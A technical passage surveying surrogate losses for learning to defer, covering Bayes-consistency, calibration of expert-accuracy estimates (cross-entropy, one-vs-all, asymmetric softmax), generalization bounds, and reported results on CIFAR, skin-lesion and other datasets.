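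The losses that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri designed for two classes have a related problem. Once the classifier is optimal, their exponential version weighs the rejection cost against $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, where $\eta$ is the probability of one of the classes. With two classes this quantity rises and falls with the classifier's chance of error. A suitable constant in the rejector's part of the loss can then put the switch between answering and rejecting in the right place. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss to an expert and found that this constant has to become

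$$\sqrt{\frac{a(x)}{1-a(x)}},$$

which changes from input to input and depends on the expert accuracy that the system is trying to learn. With three or more classes, the design fails even for a fixed rejection cost, as Ni and colleagues found.

In each of these designs, a separate rejector compares the expert's error with the classifier's surrogate loss, which is not a fixed multiple of the classifier's error. Using the 0-1 loss for the classifier would make the mixture loss consistent, but gradient methods could not train it. Liu and colleagues found a trainable alternative for systems that choose among several classifiers, all learned together. They replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss,

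$$\sum_{k\ne y}\max\Big(0,\;v_k+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big),$$

where the class scores $v_k$ must sum to zero. Its lowest expected value is $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-\max_y\eta_y)$, an exact multiple of the error rate. They multiply each classifier's running cost by the same factor, so the comparison comes out right and the loss is Bayes-consistent. They acknowledge that the hinge loss can be harder to optimize than a logarithmic one.

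### Reweighting the cases that the expert gets right

Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a variant with a parameter $\alpha\ge 0$:

$$L^{\alpha}_{\text{CE}}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbf 1[m=y]+\mathbf 1[m\ne y]\big)\log p_y(x)-\mathbf 1[m=y]\log p_\perp(x).$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ recovers the original loss. A smaller value puts less weight on the classifier's fit to cases that the expert already gets right. In the 2020 test with linear models, $\alpha=0$ did best.

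Any value other than 1 loses consistency. Let $q_y(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right when the label is $y$. The optimal outputs are then proportional to

$$\eta_y(x)\big(1-(1-\alpha)\,q_y(x)\big)\ \text{ for class } y,\qquad a(x)\ \text{ for "defer"}.$$

Suppose first that the expert is equally accurate on every label, so $q_y=a$. If $\alpha<1$, every class loses weight and the system defers too often. In the running example with $a=0.45$, the best rule is to answer with class 1, but at $\alpha=0.5$ class 1 has weight $0.5\times0.775\approx0.39$, so the system defers. If $\alpha>1$, the system defers too rarely. With $a=0.6$ and $\alpha=2$, class 1 has weight $0.8$, so the system answers when it should defer.

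The system can also choose the wrong class. Suppose the expert is right half the time when the label is class 1 and always wrong otherwise, so that $a=0.25$. At $\alpha=0$ the weights are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and 0.25 for deferring. The system therefore predicts class 2, which is right 30% of the time, although class 1 would be right 50% of the time.

Mozannar and Sontag choose $\alpha$ by measured performance rather than by a guarantee. They suggest training with $\alpha=1$ on most of the training data, then fine-tuning on the rest with values between 0 and 10. For each value, they also adjust how far the defer score must exceed the best class score, and they keep the combination with the highest system accuracy on validation data.

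### A general family of consistent losses

Nothing in the proof depends on the logarithm except the fact that cross-entropy is consistent for ordinary classification. Charusaie and colleagues proved the general statement in 2022. Let $\phi(i,g(x))$ be any consistent surrogate for classification with $K+1$ labels, evaluated as if $i$ were the true label. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j C_j-C_i\Big)\,\phi(i,g(x))$$

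is consistent for cost-sensitive learning, and for deferral without a charge it becomes

$$\phi(y,g(x))+\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\phi(\perp,g(x)).$$

Dividing the expected weights at a given $x$ by their total gives the label probabilities of an ordinary classification problem. The expected value of the new loss at $x$ is proportional to the expected $\phi$ loss in that problem. Minimizing a consistent $\phi$ selects the label with the highest probability, which here is the option with the lowest expected cost. If $\phi$ is convex, so is the new loss, because the weights are never negative.

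One member of the family uses squared differences. Its optimal scores are the normalized weights, so in the running example they are again $(0.3125, 0.1875, 0.125, 0.375)$, without a softmax. Another member treats each of the $K+1$ labels as a separate yes-or-no question.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, reach a similar family by rewriting the deferral loss itself, and they allow deferring to have any cost $\kappa(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. Let $k$ be the option that the system chooses. If $k$ is "defer", then $k$ is certainly not the true class, which gives

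$$\mathbf 1[k\ne y]\,\mathbf 1[k\neq\perp]=\mathbf 1[k\ne y]-\mathbf 1[k=\perp].$$

Substituting this into the deferral loss and collecting terms turns it into

$$\mathbf 1[k\ne y]+\big(1-\kappa(x,y)\big)\,\mathbf 1[k\ne\perp]-\big(1-\kappa(x,y)\big).$$

The last term does not depend on the system's choice. The other two are ordinary 0-1 classification losses, one with label $y$ and the other with label $\perp$. Replacing each with a surrogate gives

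$$\phi(y,g(x))+\big(1-\kappa(x,y)\big)\,\phi(\perp,g(x)).$$

With $\kappa=\mathbf 1[m\ne y]$ and the log loss, this is the 2020 surrogate. With a constant $\kappa$, it is a loss for the reject option. Setting $\kappa=0.4$ gives the same four outputs as in the running example, and in general the system follows Chow's rule. Mozannar and Sontag pointed out that their loss thereby settled the question Ni and colleagues had left open, whether a consistent loss for multiclass rejection exists.

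The restriction to costs of at most 1 keeps the weight $1-\kappa$ from becoming negative. An expert who charges a fee and is also wrong costs more than 1. The cost-sensitive weights of Mozannar and Sontag remain valid in that case, but they put some weight on every wrong class, which has the same effect as label smoothing.

The consistency guarantee for the broader family still applies only to unrestricted functions. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a case in which the cross-entropy surrogate misses a zero-error solution in a limited model class, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the broader family fails in the same way because it extends such losses.

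### A bound for finite data

Mozannar and Sontag also bounded how well a system trained on $n$ cases does on new ones. Their bound is for two classes, and it is for the pair $(\hat h,\hat r)$ with the lowest deferral loss on the training data, not for the minimizer of the surrogate. Let $e$ be the expert's overall error rate and $(h^*,r^*)$ the best pair in the families $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

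$$\begin{aligned}R_{\text{def}}(\hat h,\hat r)\le{}& R_{\text{def}}(h^*,r^*)+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal R)+\mathfrak R_{ne/2}(\mathcal R)\\&+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac e2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{ne}{8}\Big).\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels on $n$ points. For simple families it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

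The term $\mathfrak R_{ne/2}(\mathcal R)$ comes from learning when not to defer. Only the cases that the expert gets wrong show where deferring is a mistake, and there are about $ne$ of them. With 10,000 cases and an expert who is wrong 5% of the time, the term is $\mathfrak R_{250}(\mathcal R)$, as if there were only 250 cases. Mozannar and Sontag take this as evidence that deferral needs more data than rejection at a fixed cost. But the term also grows as the expert improves, even though deferring to a nearly perfect expert can do little harm, so part of it comes from looseness in the proof. The later bounds of Charusaie and colleagues cap the corresponding term at a multiple of $e$.

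Finding $(\hat h,\hat r)$ is computationally hard in general, so the bound does not apply to most systems in use. Charusaie and colleagues bounded the excess error of the minimizer of the cross-entropy surrogate. Their guarantee needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ cases, up to logarithmic factors, to bring this error down to $\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for direct minimization.

### The original experiments

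In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag tested the surrogate on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. Each expert was perfect on the first $k$ of the ten classes and guessed at random on the others, so an expert with $k=5$ was right on 55% of all images. The network was deliberately weak, with 90.47% accuracy alone, compared with 96.2% for a well-tuned version of the same design. System accuracy was as follows:

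| Classes the expert knows (2020 test) | Surrogate, $\alpha=1$ | Surrogate, $\alpha=0.5$ | Confidence comparison | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.41% | 90.92% | 90.47% | 90.40% |
| 3 | 91.47% | 91.94% | 90.71% | 90.40% |
| 5 | 93.40% | 93.66% | 92.52% | 90.40% |
| 7 | 96.49% | 97.11% | 95.50% | 90.40% |
| 9 | 97.70% | 99.00% | 98.05% | 95.09% |

Averaged over all ten experts, accuracy was about half a point higher with the consistent loss than with the confidence comparison, and about one point higher with the inconsistent variant ($\alpha=0.5$) than with the confidence comparison. The inconsistent variant also beat the consistent loss for every expert from $k=1$ to $k=9$. Some of these gaps are small for a test set of 10,000 images, where sampling error is about 0.3 points at 92% accuracy. Still, the results give no sign that consistency produced the gains. The confidence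 comparison is consistent too, and CIFAR-10 labels are almost fully determined by the image, so with unlimited data a classifier would hardly need the expert.

The mixture loss did badly, and up to $k=7$ its system almost never deferred. Mozannar and Sontag cite this as a sign that consistency matters in practice, but the pointwise analysis of $L_{\text{mix}}$ predicts too much deferral. Their explanation is that the classifier's training loss fell toward zero as the network fitted the training images, while the expert's loss stayed the same, so keeping every case gave a lower training loss. That is overfitting, which is unrelated to Bayes-consistency. The version they trained also differed from $L_{\text{mix}}$ in that it assigned a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ to an expert's error instead of 1, and it trained the classifier without influence from the rejector.

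The surrogate's advantage was clearest with little data. With 2,000 training images and the $k=5$ expert, the jointly trained system was 70.1% accurate, and the confidence comparison was 62.3% accurate. The jointly trained system classified 36% of the images itself and got 72% of those right, while the confidence comparison classified 73% itself and got 59% right. With all 50,000 images, the two systems classified nearly the same share themselves, 71% and 72%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the surrogate's advantage to training one network instead of two. Every training image in this test came with an expert prediction, and the advantage can reverse when such predictions are scarce.

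The surrogate outperformed the confidence comparison in most of the other 2020 tests, by varying margins. On CIFAR-100, it led by an average of 1.6 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes. Another test simulated a typical human annotator from real crowdworkers' labels on CIFAR-10 images. Only 5,000 images had annotator labels, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the annotator's mistakes on the rest. With the surrogate, system accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the confidence comparison and 95.2% for the annotator alone. On chest X-rays with a simulated expert, the surrogate had a higher area under the ROC curve for all five conditions. This measures how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones. The two methods were about equal at detecting hate speech.

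None of these tests involved a fee for consulting the expert or more than one expert at a time. Later work found that the classifier can perform worse in both situations. Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) with first identifying underfitting in the single-expert setting. They attribute a related problem with several experts to the loss, which gives a training case more weight when more experts get it right.

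## Can the deferral score be read as the expert's chance of being right?

The cross-entropy surrogate leads to the right decision in the running example, but its defer output is 0.375, while the expert is right with probability 0.6. Users of a deferral system may want to know this probability. A hospital with few specialists could use it to choose which cases they see, and a doctor could use it to check whether the system's judgments are sensible. Verma (2022) adds in *On the Calibration of Learning to Defer Systems* that such probabilities would help find what went wrong after a misdiagnosis.

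Let $\hat a(x)$ be a model's estimate of the expert accuracy $a(x)$. The estimate is calibrated if, for every value $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(m=y\mid \hat a(x)=v\big)=v.$$

Among all cases scored 70%, for example, the expert should be right in 70%. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort the test cases into bins by their estimates. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then

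$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i b_i\,|u_i-v_i|,$$

where $b_i$ is the share of cases in bin $i$, $u_i$ is their average estimate, and $v_i$ is the share of them that the expert gets right.

In this section, "calibrated" always describes estimates, but the literature also applies the word to losses. A loss is calibrated with respect to the deferral loss if, at each input, nearly minimizing it also nearly minimizes the deferral loss. For unrestricted functions, this amounts to Bayes-consistency. "Calibration" has this meaning in the title of Ni and colleagues' 2019 paper.

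A system trained with a consistent loss can make correct decisions even when its probabilities are wrong. The Bayes rule only compares the expert's accuracy with the largest class probability, so exact probabilities are sufficient for correct deferral but not necessary, as Verma notes. If a network's outputs in the running example were $(0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.65)$ instead of the optimal $(0.3125, 0.1875, 0.125, 0.375)$, the system would still correctly defer.

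Calibration does not guarantee correct deferral either. Suppose an expert is always right on half of the inputs and always wrong on the other half, and the classifier is right with probability 0.7 everywhere. An estimate of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but a system using it would never defer and would have an accuracy of 70%. Deferring only the inputs that the expert gets right would raise this to 85%. A low ECE is therefore useful only if the estimates also distinguish the inputs the expert gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

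### Recovering expert accuracy from the cross-entropy surrogate

At the optimum of the cross-entropy surrogate, the defer output is $p_\perp=a/(1+a)$. Solving for $a$ gives the estimate

$$\hat a(x)=\frac{p_\perp(x)}{1-p_\perp(x)}=\frac{\exp(g_\perp(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k(x))}.$$

In the running example this is $0.375/0.625=0.6$, which is the expert's true chance of being right. Dividing the three class outputs by 0.625 recovers the class probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

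The estimate is a valid probability only when $p_\perp$ is at most 1/2, but a softmax output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.9 would give estimated probabilities of 1.5 and 9. The formula also magnifies smaller errors. If the defer output in the running example were 0.45 instead of 0.375, the estimated accuracy would rise from 0.6 to 0.82.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) identified this problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. In their example, two classes are equally likely and the expert is always right. The optimal outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferral, though one might expect a defer output close to 1 because the classifier can only guess. A network whose defer output rises above 1/2 still makes the right decision, but its estimate of the expert's chance of being right is no longer a valid probability. This doesn't contradict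 the consistency proof, because the exact minimizer never has a defer output above 1/2, but trained networks only approximate that minimizer.

To see how often the problem occurs, Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they rounded these estimates down to 1, the ECE was 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for a loss they designed to avoid the problem.

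The two figures for the cross-entropy surrogate are hard to reconcile. If 39.4% of the images have an estimate of 1 and the expert is right on 75% of them, those images alone should add almost 10 points to the ECE. The simulated expert may have been more accurate than the description suggests, or the figures may come from different training runs. Both figures still indicate that the estimates were too high.

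A simpler estimate is the defer output $p_\perp$ itself, since it always lies between 0 and 1. Verma and Nalisnick compared it with the other two estimates in four settings. Their useful expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, while their random expert guessed on all ten. In two of the settings, they replaced the training labels with random ones.

| ECE for expert accuracy (2022 test) | One-vs-all loss | Cross-entropy, $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$ | Cross-entropy, $p_\perp$ alone |
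|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels, useful expert | 1.68% | 3.32% | 37.15% |
| Real labels, random expert | 0.68% | 3.72% | 2.83% |
| Random labels, useful expert | 2.05% | 2.07% | 39.06% |
| Random labels, random expert | 0.53% | 0.97% | 0.04% |

Theory predicts the poor result for $p_\perp$ in the first row. When the expert is certain to be right, the optimal defer output is 1/2, which is 50 percentage points too low. This happens on 70% of the images, so the expected ECE is about 35%. When the expert is right 10% of the time, the optimal output is $0.1/1.1\approx0.09$, which is nearly correct, so the output can look well calibrated only when the expert is rarely right.

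### A separate yes-or-no question for each label

The loss that Verma and Nalisnick proposed uses the same $K+1$ scores but converts each one to a probability on its own. The logistic function

$$\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. The estimated probability of class $k$ is $\sigma(g_k(x))$, and the estimated accuracy of the expert is $\sigma(g_\perp(x))$, which cannot exceed 1. The system still chooses the option with the highest score.

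Training treats each score as the answer to a yes-or-no question. For class $k$ the question is whether the label is $k$, and for the defer score it is whether the expert is right. With the logistic loss $\phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$, which is small when $u$ is large and positive, the one-vs-all loss on one case is

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{OvA}}={}&\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)\\&+\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbf 1[m\ne y]\,\phi(-g_\perp).\end{aligned}$$

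The first line raises the score of the true class and lowers those of the other classes. The second line raises the defer score if the expert was right and lowers it otherwise. In the cross-entropy surrogate, the $K+1$ outputs sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

The consistency proof uses output codes, a general method for splitting a problem with many classes into two-class problems. A code is a table with a row for each class and a column for each two-class problem. An entry of $+1$ means "yes" and $-1$ means "no". For three classes and an expert, the table is:

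| True label | Is it class 1? | Is it class 2? | Is it class 3? | Is the expert right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ if $m=1$, otherwise $-1$ |
| 2 | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ if $m=2$, otherwise $-1$ |
| 3 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ if $m=3$, otherwise $-1$ |

The last column of this output code depends on the expert's answer, whereas every entry of an ordinary output code is fixed. This dependence is the main new step in the construction. Summing the logistic losses along the true label's row gives $L_{\text{OvA}}$.

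Averaging over the label and the expert's answer at a fixed $x$ then gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\eta_k\,\phi(g_k)+(1-\eta_k)\,\phi(-g_k)\big]+a\,\phi(g_\perp)+(1-a)\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

Each score appears in only one part of this sum, so it is possible to minimize the parts separately. Each part has the form $q\,\phi(u)+(1-q)\,\phi(-u)$, with derivative $\sigma(u)-q$. It is smallest when $\sigma(u)=q$, or equivalently when

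$$u=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This quantity is the log-odds of $q$. Therefore, at the optimum, $\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k$ and $\sigma(g_\perp)=a$. Log-odds increase with probability, so the option most likely to be right has the highest score, and the system follows the Bayes rule. The proof also works for other two-class losses whose minimizer is an increasing function of the probability, such as the exponential and squared losses.

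In the running example, the optimal class scores are the log-odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are 0, about $-0.85$ and about $-1.39$. The defer score is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, the highest of the four, so the system defers. Applying $\sigma$ to the defer score gives 0.6, the expert's chance of being right, without any correction.

The main drawback is that the loss does not force the class estimates to sum to 1. The optimal estimates do, but those of a trained network generally do not. Two classes could both have an estimate above 0.5, which is impossible for real probabilities. Verma looked for such contradictions in a set of handwritten digits that mixes clear images with deliberately ambiguous ones, and found them in about 1% of test images. They also appeared in 0.4% of images from a different dataset that the network had not trained on. This suggests that such contradictions are rare,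 though class estimates can have the wrong sum without any two exceeding 0.5.

Montreuil and colleagues object that the largest class estimate is then not directly comparable with the expert's estimate, and deferral depends on comparing the two. Verma and Nalisnick's own results give some reason for concern. In the setting with real labels and a useful expert, the ECE was 6.92% for the one-vs-all classifier's confidence and 1.68% for the estimate of the expert's accuracy. But the cross-entropy surrogate's classifier did no better, with an ECE of 7.92%.

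### Skin lesions and system accuracy

Verma and Nalisnick also tested the estimates on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The "expert" was another neural network, which was right on 74% of the images. It saw extra information, including the patient's age, to imitate a doctor who knows more than the classifier. They compared the distributions of the expert's estimated and true chances of error using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the values in one distribution to reproduce the other. The distance was 8.02 ± 1.37 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.72 ± 1.77 for the cross-entropy surrogate.

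This is a large difference, but the measure compares whole distributions, not individual cases. A model that assigned the right set of values to the wrong patients would have a distance of zero. The result therefore shows that the one-vs-all estimates had a more realistic overall spread, but not that they identified the lesions on which the expert was likely to fail.

Better estimates did not reduce system accuracy in these 2022 experiments. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right 70% of the time on two to eight of the classes, the one-vs-all loss had a small but consistent advantage. Verma and Nalisnick also varied the share of cases the system could defer in three other tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying galaxies and diagnosing skin lesions. The one-vs-all loss matched the best competing method on skin lesions and did better than all the competing methods on hate speech and galaxies.

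They attribute part of this success to calibration. In a follow-up test, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction, to the one-vs-all defer score. It divides scores by a constant chosen on held-out data to make the probabilities fit better. This raised system accuracy slightly. Because the trained network stayed the same, the test is the most direct evidence in their experiments that calibration itself helps. The comparison between the two losses is less conclusive, since changing the loss also changes how the classifier learns.

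Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to apply such a correction to the cross-entropy surrogate, because its scores are interdependent and its estimate can exceed 1. A table of the expert's observed accuracy for each range of the defer output could at least make the reported numbers correct on average. Building the table would require held-out cases with expert predictions, and it could improve the decisions only if the system also used the corrected numbers to decide.

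### Symmetry as the cause

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proved that estimates above 1 have a more general cause than softmax, even though the one-vs-all loss replaces softmax and avoids them. The theorem concerns the family of deferral losses that Charusaie and colleagues built from any consistent classification loss $\phi$ for $K+1$ labels. Most common choices of $\phi$ are symmetric, which means that exchanging two labels along with their scores leaves the loss unchanged. Ordinary cross-entropy is symmetric because it has the same formula for every label.

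Suppose $\phi$ is symmetric and some function recovers $\eta$ and $a$ from the optimal scores. Then, by the theorem, there is such a function whose estimate of expert accuracy has no upper limit. Any bounded alternative must agree with this function on every set of scores that is optimal for some possible $\eta$ and $a$, so it changes the unbounded estimate only where that estimate is meaningless.

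The normalized probabilities of the previous section, $t_k=\eta_k/(1+a)$ for the classes and $t_\perp=a/(1+a)$ for deferring, determine the optimal scores. Because $a$ is at most 1, $t_\perp$ is at most 1/2, while $t_k$ can be as large as 1. For example, if class 1 is certain and the expert is right with probability 0.25, then $t_1=0.8$ and $t_\perp=0.2$.

If we swap the class 1 score and the defer score in the optimal scores for that case, then by symmetry the new scores are optimal for $t_1=0.2$ and $t_\perp=0.8$. No expert could produce these probabilities, because they correspond to an accuracy of $0.8/0.2=4$. But a network can output the swapped scores as easily as the original ones, and nothing in a symmetric loss rules them out. As the defer probability in this construction approaches 1, the estimated accuracy grows without bound.

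The general family also contains a symmetric one-vs-all loss, which shows that removing softmax is not enough. Like the loss of Verma and Nalisnick, it has a yes-or-no question for each of the $K+1$ labels, but when the expert is right, it adds a second full set of questions with "defer" as the correct label. This puts a total weight of $1+a$ on each question, so the optimal outputs are $\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k/(1+a)$ and $\sigma(g_\perp)=a/(1+a)$. In the running example, these are the same four numbers that the cross-entropy surrogate gives, and the formula for recovering $a$ can again exceed 1.

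The one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick also belongs to the general family, but with an asymmetric $\phi$. If $\phi$ instead denotes the logistic loss, the loss for the label "defer" is $\phi(g_\perp)-\phi(-g_\perp)$, which simplifies to $-g_\perp$. The loss for a class is the usual sum of $K+1$ logistic terms. Few people would choose such an asymmetric loss for ordinary classification, so it would have been hard to find among known classification losses.

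The theorem shows that symmetry is sufficient to make the estimates unbounded, but it does not rule out unbounded estimates for every asymmetric loss. A bounded estimate can still be inaccurate, since a network can be overconfident even when its estimates stay between 0 and 1.

### Why clipping is not a repair

Replacing every estimate above 1 with 1 makes it a valid probability, but also implies that the expert cannot be wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the correct value for the images with estimates above 1 was at most 0.75. As Cao and colleagues point out, choosing a better upper limit than 1 would require knowing the expert's accuracy in advance.

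Clipping also leaves errors in estimates below 1 uncorrected. For example, a defer output of 0.48 gives an estimate of 0.92, which clipping doesn't change even if the expert is right only 60% of the time. It also removes the ranking among cases whose estimates were above 1. If 39.4% of all images have an estimate of exactly 1, and a specialist has time for only some of the deferred images, the specialist can't use the estimates to choose among those tied at 1.

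### A softmax with a different formula for deferral

Cao and colleagues kept softmax for the classes and designed a separate formula for the expert. In their asymmetric softmax, the class estimates leave out the defer score:

$$\hat\eta_y=\frac{\exp(g_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k)}.$$

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is

$$\hat a=\frac{\exp(g_\perp)}{\exp(g_\perp)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k)-\max_{k\le K}\exp(g_k)}.$$

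The class estimates always sum to 1, and $\hat a$ always lies between 0 and 1. The loss combines ordinary cross-entropy for the label with a two-class log loss for whether the expert is right:

$$L_{\text{ASM}}=-\log\hat\eta_y-\mathbf 1[m=y]\log\hat a-\mathbf 1[m\neq y]\log(1-\hat a).$$

At the optimum, the first term makes $\hat\eta$ equal to the true class probabilities, and the other two terms make $\hat a$ equal to $a$. Both can hold at once because the defer score can still vary when the class scores are fixed.

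The subtracted maximum is there to keep the order of the options. Let $M$ be the largest of the exponentiated class scores, $S$ the sum of the others, and $D$ the exponentiated defer score. Then the estimates for the top class and the expert are

$$\hat\eta_{\max}=\frac{M}{M+S},\qquad \hat a=\frac{D}{D+S}.$$

Both estimates have the form $z/(z+S)$, which increases with $z$. So $\hat a$ is larger than $\hat\eta_{\max}$ exactly when $D$ is larger than $M$, and the option with the highest score also has the highest estimated probability. When the estimates are correct, choosing the highest score therefore follows the Bayes rule, which makes the loss consistent.

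In the running example, let the exponentiated class scores be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then $M=0.5$ and $S=0.3+0.2=0.5$. For the estimated probability that the expert is right to be 0.6, $D$ must satisfy $D/(D+0.5)=0.6$, so $D=0.75$. This is larger than $M$, so the system defers. If the expert were right with probability 0.4, $D$ would be about 0.33 and the system would answer with class 1.

Without the subtraction, the denominator would be $D+1$, and the order could change. An expert with accuracy 0.4 would have $D\approx0.67$, which is larger than class 1's 0.5. The system would then defer to an expert who is right 40% of the time, although its own answer would be right 50% of the time.

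This construction has two drawbacks. First, the asymmetric softmax loss is not convex in the scores, because subtracting the maximum creates a kink wherever two classes tie for the highest score. The one-vs-all and cross-entropy surrogates are both convex. Second, the expert's answers affect the training of the class scores, as Montreuil and colleagues show. When the expert is right, one way to raise $\hat a$ is to lower $S$, so training pushes down the score of every class except the one with the highest score, even if one of those pushed down is the true class. In the running example, this adds $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ to the gradient for class 2 and $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ to the gradient for class 3. These effects average out to zero at the optimum, but they can interfere with learning before then.

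### A bound that includes the classifier

Cao and colleagues also proved how much error can remain when training has not quite reached the optimum. Let $\Delta_{\text{sur}}$ be the excess surrogate loss, meaning the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. Let $\Delta_{\text{def}}$ be the excess deferral loss, and let $\Delta_{\text{class}}$ be the excess error rate of the classifier if it had to answer every input itself. Then

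$$\max(\Delta_{\text{class}},\Delta_{\text{def}})\le\sqrt{2\,\Delta_{\text{sur}}}.$$

For example, an excess surrogate loss of 0.005 guarantees that the system's error and the error of the classifier alone are each within 10 percentage points of their best possible values. To guarantee that both are within 1 point, the excess surrogate loss would have to fall to 0.00005.

The proof first bounds the errors in the estimated probabilities, then the loss in accuracy they can cause. The excess surrogate loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated class probabilities, plus the same quantity for the expert's accuracy. Pinsker's inequality bounds the estimation errors in terms of these divergences. If the system chooses the wrong option, it must have overestimated that option or underestimated the best one, and the loss in accuracy is at most the sum of the two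 errors.

The part about the classifier is useful because a system could have the lowest possible deferral loss and still have a classifier that is wrong on every input that goes to the expert. This is possible because the Bayes rule does not depend on how the classifier would answer those inputs. Such a classifier would be a problem if the expert became unavailable or had time for fewer cases. The bound rules it out when the excess surrogate loss is small. But like Bayes-consistency, the bound compares the system with the best unrestricted functions.

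### How the losses compared

In 2023, Cao and colleagues compared the cross-entropy surrogate, the two one-vs-all losses and asymmetric softmax. They clipped the unbounded estimates to 1 and made no other corrections. The first tests used CIFAR-100 and a simulated expert who knew the first 20, 40 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. For an expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 classes, the averages over five runs were:

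| Loss (2023 test) | System error | Coverage | ECE for the expert | System error if at most 10% can go to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 24.05% | 60.25% | 18.70% | 42.30% |
| Symmetric one-vs-all | 25.29% | 69.08% | 7.47% | 36.67% |
| One-vs-all (Verma and Nalisnick) | 22.81% | 79.76% | 6.10% | 27.19% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.48% | 92.63% | 5.58% | 22.48% |

In the last column, the expert can take at most 10% of the images. If a system would have deferred more, the classifier answered the excess, starting with the images on which the expert's estimated accuracy was lowest. Asymmetric softmax deferred only about 7%, so the limit had no effect. With the cross-entropy surrogate, the classifier had to answer an additional 30% or so of all images, and system error rose by 18 points. On those additional images, the classifier must have made about 61 more errors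 per hundred than the expert. Poor estimates of the expert's accuracy may have led to a bad choice of images, but a gap this large also suggests that the classifier had learned little about the cases that would normally be deferred.

The advantage in system error did not appear in every setting. When the expert was right 94% of the time on 60 classes, the error was 18.69% (standard error 0.88 points) with the cross-entropy surrogate and 19.30% (0.58 points) with asymmetric softmax, so neither was clearly better. But the cross-entropy surrogate deferred about 60% of the images to the expert, while asymmetric softmax deferred only 15%. The cross-entropy surrogate also had the higher ECE, at 11.10% compared with 5.96%. With a narrower expert who knew 20 classes, the ECEs were similar, at 4.86% for the cross-entropy surrogate and 4.63% for asymmetric softmax.

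Cao and colleagues also used four datasets with expert predictions based on human labels or other recorded information. CIFAR-10H contains human labels for CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet-16H contains human labels for photographs from 16 categories, with noise added to the images. Two noise levels appear below.

| ECE for the expert (2023 test) | Cross-entropy surrogate | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
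|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.64% | 2.46% | 0.95% | 0.94% |
| Hate speech | 3.95% | 1.77% | 1.73% | 1.53% |
| ImageNet-16H, lower noise | 18.31% | 12.79% | 8.69% | 7.39% |
| ImageNet-16H, higher noise | 22.92% | 11.68% | 11.57% | 8.13% |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69% | 6.73% | 3.98% | 3.87% |

Asymmetric softmax had the lowest ECE on all of them, although the difference from the one-vs-all loss was often negligible. The results only partly fit the theorem. Both symmetric losses have unbounded estimates, but the symmetric one-vs-all loss was much better calibrated than the cross-entropy surrogate in most tests. On hate speech and the noisier ImageNet-16H photographs, it was almost as well calibrated as the asymmetric one-vs-all loss. Symmetry explains why impossible estimates can occur, but their frequency and size seem to depend on the rest of the loss.

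On the noisier ImageNet-16H photographs, system error was 12.59% for asymmetric softmax, 14.17% for one-vs-all and 15.08% for the cross-entropy surrogate. Coverage was 39%, 22% and 26%, respectively. The one-vs-all loss had half the ECE of the cross-entropy surrogate but deferred to the expert more often. When deferral was limited to 10%, its system error was higher than the surrogate's, at 71.14% compared with 68.58%. Error under this limit was high with every loss because a simple linear classifier had to answer most of the images. In this setting, better estimates of the expert's accuracy did not make up for a weak classifier.

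### Calibrated deferral since 2025

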